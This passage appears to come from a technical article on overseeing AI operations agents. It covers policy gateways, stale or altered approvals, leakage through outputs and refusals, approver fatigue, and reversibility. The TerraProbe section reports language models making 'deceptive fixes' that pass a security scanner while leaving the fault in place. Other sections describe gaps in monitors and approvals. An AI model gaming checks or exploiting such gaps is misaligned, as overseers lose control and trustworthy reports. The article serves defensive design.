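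- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps. If $\hat P(\sigma)$ is false, then it is already false for the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$, for some $i$.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which have the form "this never happens". "No agent deletes a production database" is one.

A rule must be a safety property for a gateway to enforce it, but that is not enough. "At least four servers are always in service" is a safety property, and a gateway can refuse a removal that would break it, but it cannot prevent a crash that would do the same.

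"Service is eventually restored" is not a safety property. However long the shop has been down, it might still come back, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Schneider notes that a maximum waiting time changes this. "The shop is never down for more than ten minutes" is a safety property, because the rule has definitely been broken once the shop has been down for longer than that. But stopping the agent at that point does not bring the shop back and may prevent the repair. The team needs a way to respond to the outage, such as an alarm that calls an engineer or a separate program that returns the last removed servers to service.

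The policy "no secret influenced this output" fails the first condition, because a monitor that sees only one run cannot check it. Suppose an agent that can read a company's accounts writes "no change needed" to a supplier. The message reveals nothing if the agent would have written it whatever the accounts contained, but the supplier learns something confidential if the agent writes it only when the company is short of money. The message is the same in both cases, so the monitor would need to know what the agent would have written if the accounts had been different. A refusal can also leak information, if the gateway refuses a request only when a secret has a certain value.

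In the experiment by Millstone and colleagues, a few agents could reveal protected values that had never reached them. The gateway had worked correctly and kept the values out of the exchange, but that is all it can guarantee. Millstone and colleagues expressly do not claim that protected data had no influence on the output.

A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that implies the one the team wants. A ban on every outside message after an agent has read the accounts would prevent that leak, but it would also block many harmless messages. In the extreme case, Schneider notes, a policy that permits no runs satisfies every safety property but is useless. Millstone and colleagues suggest milder restrictions, such as a limit on related queries or a minimum size for the groups in an answer, but have not tested them.

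### Approving a request that may be out of date

When a rule cannot separate harmful requests from useful ones, the gateway can hold a request and ask a person. The approval has to cover the exact request. In the record of the `orders-old` deletion, approval `apr-208` covers an operation and a database but not the arguments. If the agent had changed `skip_final_snapshot` to `true` after the operator approved, a gateway that compared only the covered fields would have allowed a deletion with no final backup. The approval should contain a digest of the whole request, and the gateway should recalculate the digest and compare it with the approved one before sending the request.

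It is easy to leave out part of a request when storing it. The prototype from Millstone and colleagues keeps a held call's method, path, body, agent and policy version, but omits its query parameters, its headers and the state that the gateway had looked up. This gap did no harm in their tests because the prototype never sends a held call. They say their production system ties each decision to a digest of the request, the person who decided and the policy version.

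An approval should also expire and allow only one action. Retries complicate the one-action limit. In the example record, the provider rejected attempt 2 with a rate-limit error, so attempt 3 could safely use the same approval. But after a timeout, the deletion may or may not have started, so the gateway should check the database before trying again.

An exact, recent approval can still be wrong by the time the gateway uses it. If the operator had approved deleting `orders-old` because nobody was using the database, and a reporting job had connected in the 13 seconds before the deletion, the reason for the approval would no longer have applied. The gateway should store the facts the approver saw, check them again just before it acts, and send the request back to the approver if an important fact has changed.

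This second check shortens the dangerous interval but does not remove it, since the state could change again before the provider acts. Some control planes can reduce the risk further. For example, a Kubernetes delete request can specify the object version the caller expects, and the API server rejects the request if the object has changed. This protects against edits to the object itself but not against a new user of the database.

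### OpenKedge and the Sovereign Assurance Boundary

In two designs by He and Yu, *OpenKedge* (April 2026) and the Sovereign Assurance Boundary (June 2026), the agent proposes a change instead of making it. A policy engine compares the proposal with the current state of the infrastructure, and approval grants only narrow, temporary authority. Both designs assume that an attacker may have taken control of the agent.

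| | OpenKedge | Sovereign Assurance Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Result of approval | A contract with the action, the resource and an expiry time | A signed certificate with the contract, a digest of the evidence, any approvals, the policy version and an expiry time |
| Holder of the credential | The agent, for the approved task only | A separate broker, never the agent |
| Check of current state | When it evaluates the proposal | At that point and again just before the action |
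| Withdrawal before expiry | None described | The broker rejects certificates issued before the latest revocation |
| Tests | Simulated conflicts and cloud changes | 500 labelled proposals on one workstation, with simulated targets |

For AWS, OpenKedge issues a temporary credential whose session policy names only the approved resource, much as AWS DevOps Agent does. On simulated infrastructure, He and Yu tested OpenKedge against two mistakes. In one, an agent tried to shut down a server it had classed as unused, and the policy engine blocked the change because other systems depended on the server. In the other, the agent tried to reduce capacity during heavy traffic, and the engine blocked that too. He and Yu do not report how many times they ran each test or how often the engine blocked a harmless change.

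They also sent 10,000 concurrent proposals through the system, with policy evaluation taking 11 milliseconds on average. Each time they repeated the test, they got the same decisions and final state, so the outcome did not depend on the order in which messages arrived. But a system can repeat a wrong decision just as consistently. The design also has a gap in cases like the shop's, because OpenKedge defines a conflict as a relation between two proposals. With six servers and a minimum of four, no two removals conflict, but three together break the limit. Only a policy that counted removals would catch this, and people have to write OpenKedge's policies by hand.

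He and Yu's design guarantees that the agent stays within the approved contract, provided the design's trusted parts work. They present safe execution as a guarantee, but a valid contract can still tell the agent to delete the wrong database.

The Sovereign Assurance Boundary deals more fully with stale approvals. Just before a change, its broker verifies the certificate's signature and expiry, confirms that the policy has not changed, and compares the live state with the evidence behind the approval. If it cannot check whether someone has revoked the certificate, it refuses high-consequence changes. The system also scores each proposal for its reach, added privileges, sensitive data, difficulty of reversal and uncertainty. For instance, a restart needs only a policy check, a firewall change needs human signatures, and no agent may delete audit logs.

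This score applies to one proposal at a time. Removing one web server might score low each of six times, so the team would still have to include the running total of removals in the policy or the evidence.

To test the prototype, He and Yu had three engineers label 500 proposals with the correct decision, then ran the full set five times. The system chose the same level of review as the engineers in 96.8% of cases and sent 68.2% fewer actions to a person than a process in which people approve everything. It wrongly admitted 0.4%. If that is a share of all 2,500 attempts, it equals ten errors, which could come from two proposals being wrongly admitted in every run. The broker's check took a median of 0.15 milliseconds, and review by three automated validators took 185 milliseconds.

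These figures show that the checks are fast enough to use. He and Yu list several simpler controls, including fixed permissions and human approval alone, but report no results for them, so the figures do not show that the design is an improvement. The prototype changed no real infrastructure, and the paper's four case studies, including a firewall change and a log export, describe how the design should behave.

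### How carefully people read requests

Both designs still send their most consequential proposals to a person, so they depend heavily on that person reading them. The available evidence is mostly about how often agents interrupt people. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) presents a system for coding agents, separate from the Aegis gateway described earlier, and analyses 28,087 tool calls from 52 real sessions. Ordinary permission prompts would have required an answer for 53.31% of the calls, or about 288 times per session.

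Zhao argues that people who see so many prompts come to approve them by reflex, and cites earlier research on security warnings. But the study does not measure attention. It assumes five seconds per prompt to estimate review time, and nobody timed the developers or gave them a bad request to see whether they would notice. The paper by He and Yu does not test this either. Their design shows the approver a short, structured proposal instead of a transcript, which seems likely to help, but they list careless approval under pressure as a remaining risk.

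Zhao proposes asking for approval less often. Aegis OS lets the agent work freely on a copy of the project and requires approval before the agent can move its changes into the original. On the same sessions, this cut the prompt rate to 1.12%, or about six prompts per session. But each prompt covers far more work, and a developer who skimmed 288 small requests might also skim six large ones.

A team can test how well its approvers review requests. The gateway can occasionally add a request that a careful reader would reject, such as a deletion whose stated reason concerns a different database, and refuse to carry it out whatever the answer. The share of these test requests that people approve directly measures how well approval works. Response times are weaker evidence because they can include time before the request was opened. The operator in the example record answered after 3 minutes and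 20 seconds, but may have had the request open for only the last five seconds.

### Passing a check without repairing the fault

An agent can also do permitted work that leaves the original problem in place. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) studied this using Terraform files with security faults. They gave three language models each file and one finding from Checkov, a program that scans such files for known faults, and asked for the smallest change that would fix it. Each model produced 96 repairs, with one attempt at each. Of these, 68 were for real projects and 28 were for files in which the researchers had planted a fault.

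| Result for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Repairs, of 96 |
|---|---|
| Checkov no longer reported the targeted fault | 80 (83.3%) |
| Checkov reported no faults at all | 10 (10.4%) |
| Terraform could produce a plan | 38 (39.6%) |

Much of the drop from 83.3% to 10.4% may have little to do with the quality of the repairs. The models had instructions to leave unrelated parts of the file alone, so any other fault already there would normally remain.

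People examined the 37 repairs whose plans the researchers could compare with the originals. All 23 repairs of planted faults were sound. Of the 14 repairs to real projects, 10 passed the scan but left the fault in place, three were sound, and one failed the scan. GPT-4o left the fault in 9 of 14 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 8.

Alsaid and colleagues call these "deceptive fixes". The term describes the result, and the study did not test whether a model meant to mislead anyone. In nine of Gemini's ten cases, the targeted check was the same one, which Alsaid and colleagues describe as a check for permission policies that apply to every resource. They say the models rearranged the policy so that Checkov no longer recognised the fault, while the broad permission remained. Anyone who relies on the finding should compare that description with Checkov's own list of checks, because nearly all of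 the evidence depends on this one check.

The rate of 10 in 14 is also unlikely to hold more widely. When the researchers supplied missing set-up files so that Terraform could plan more of the real projects, they examined another 31 repairs and found no deceptive fixes. Across all 45 real-project repairs, the share falls from 71% to 22%. The models are now old, and the prompt did not explain the purpose of the check. The study shows that a repair can pass a scanner without fixing the fault, but it gives no reliable rate for current agents.

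For an operations agent, the equivalent is an alert that stops while the service remains broken. The policy engine doesn't block this, since the agent made only permitted changes. The team should therefore test the outcome independently of the check the agent was trying to pass. After a permissions repair, a program can attempt the access that the repair was meant to remove and confirm that the attempt fails. Alsaid and colleagues likewise recommend comparing what a policy permits before and after a repair. For the shop, the test might be a trial purchase, because six servers can pass their health checks while every order fails.

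### Making harm reversible

Nobody can write a rule for every harmful sequence of actions, and approvers make mistakes, so a team can try to make sure it can undo whatever gets through. This is a strong way to address the limits described above because it doesn't require anyone to predict the mistake.

One method is to delay deletion, as Railway now does. The agent must not have permission to end the delay early. The shop could similarly take servers out of service without shutting them down, so that an engineer could bring them back in seconds.

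Backups protect against mistakes that people discover later, provided the agent cannot damage the backups too. They should be in a separate account that none of the agent's credentials can reach, with a lock that prevents early deletion. The team also needs to practise restoring them. A restored database lacks everything written since the last copy, so restoring from a nightly backup could lose a day of orders.

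Staged changes limit how much goes wrong at once. An agent can change one server, wait while a program compares its error rate with that of the other servers, and continue only if the rates match. Aegis OS goes further and gives each coding agent its own copy of the files, with snapshots the agent can restore. Copying 1,000 files took 6.3 milliseconds on a Mac. A large production database with live traffic is much harder to duplicate, and a test copy may not reveal a fault that appears only under load.

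Restoring a system also does not undo what happened while it was broken. Railway recovered the PocketOS database, but by then customers had arrived to collect cars with no reservation on record. For some actions there is little or nothing to restore:

| Action | What the team can recover | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a database that has an isolated backup | The data, up to the last copy | Later changes and the hours of lost service |
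| Take every server out of service | The servers | Orders that customers gave up on |
| Disclose a password | Future security, by changing the password | Anything that someone has already done with it |
| Disclose customer records | Nothing, once someone else has a copy | The customers' privacy |
| Send customers a false notice | Some trust, with a correction | Decisions they made because of the notice |
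| Destroy the only key to encrypted data | Nothing | The data |

Under the Sovereign Assurance Boundary, withdrawing authority by revoking a certificate stops an action that has not yet happened, but He and Yu accept that it cannot undo a completed one.

A control on disclosure has to work before the data leave. In one of He and Yu's case studies, an agent investigating a fault asks to export database logs that may contain personal data. The proposal must name the source tables, the destination and the data to remove. The system rejects it if policy forbids exporting that kind of data, and otherwise requires compliance checks and human signatures on the redacted version. The signatures protect personal data only if the redaction is complete, and it may miss a name in free text. If the agent can find the fault without personal data, the team should remove that data from the logs before the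 agent can read them.
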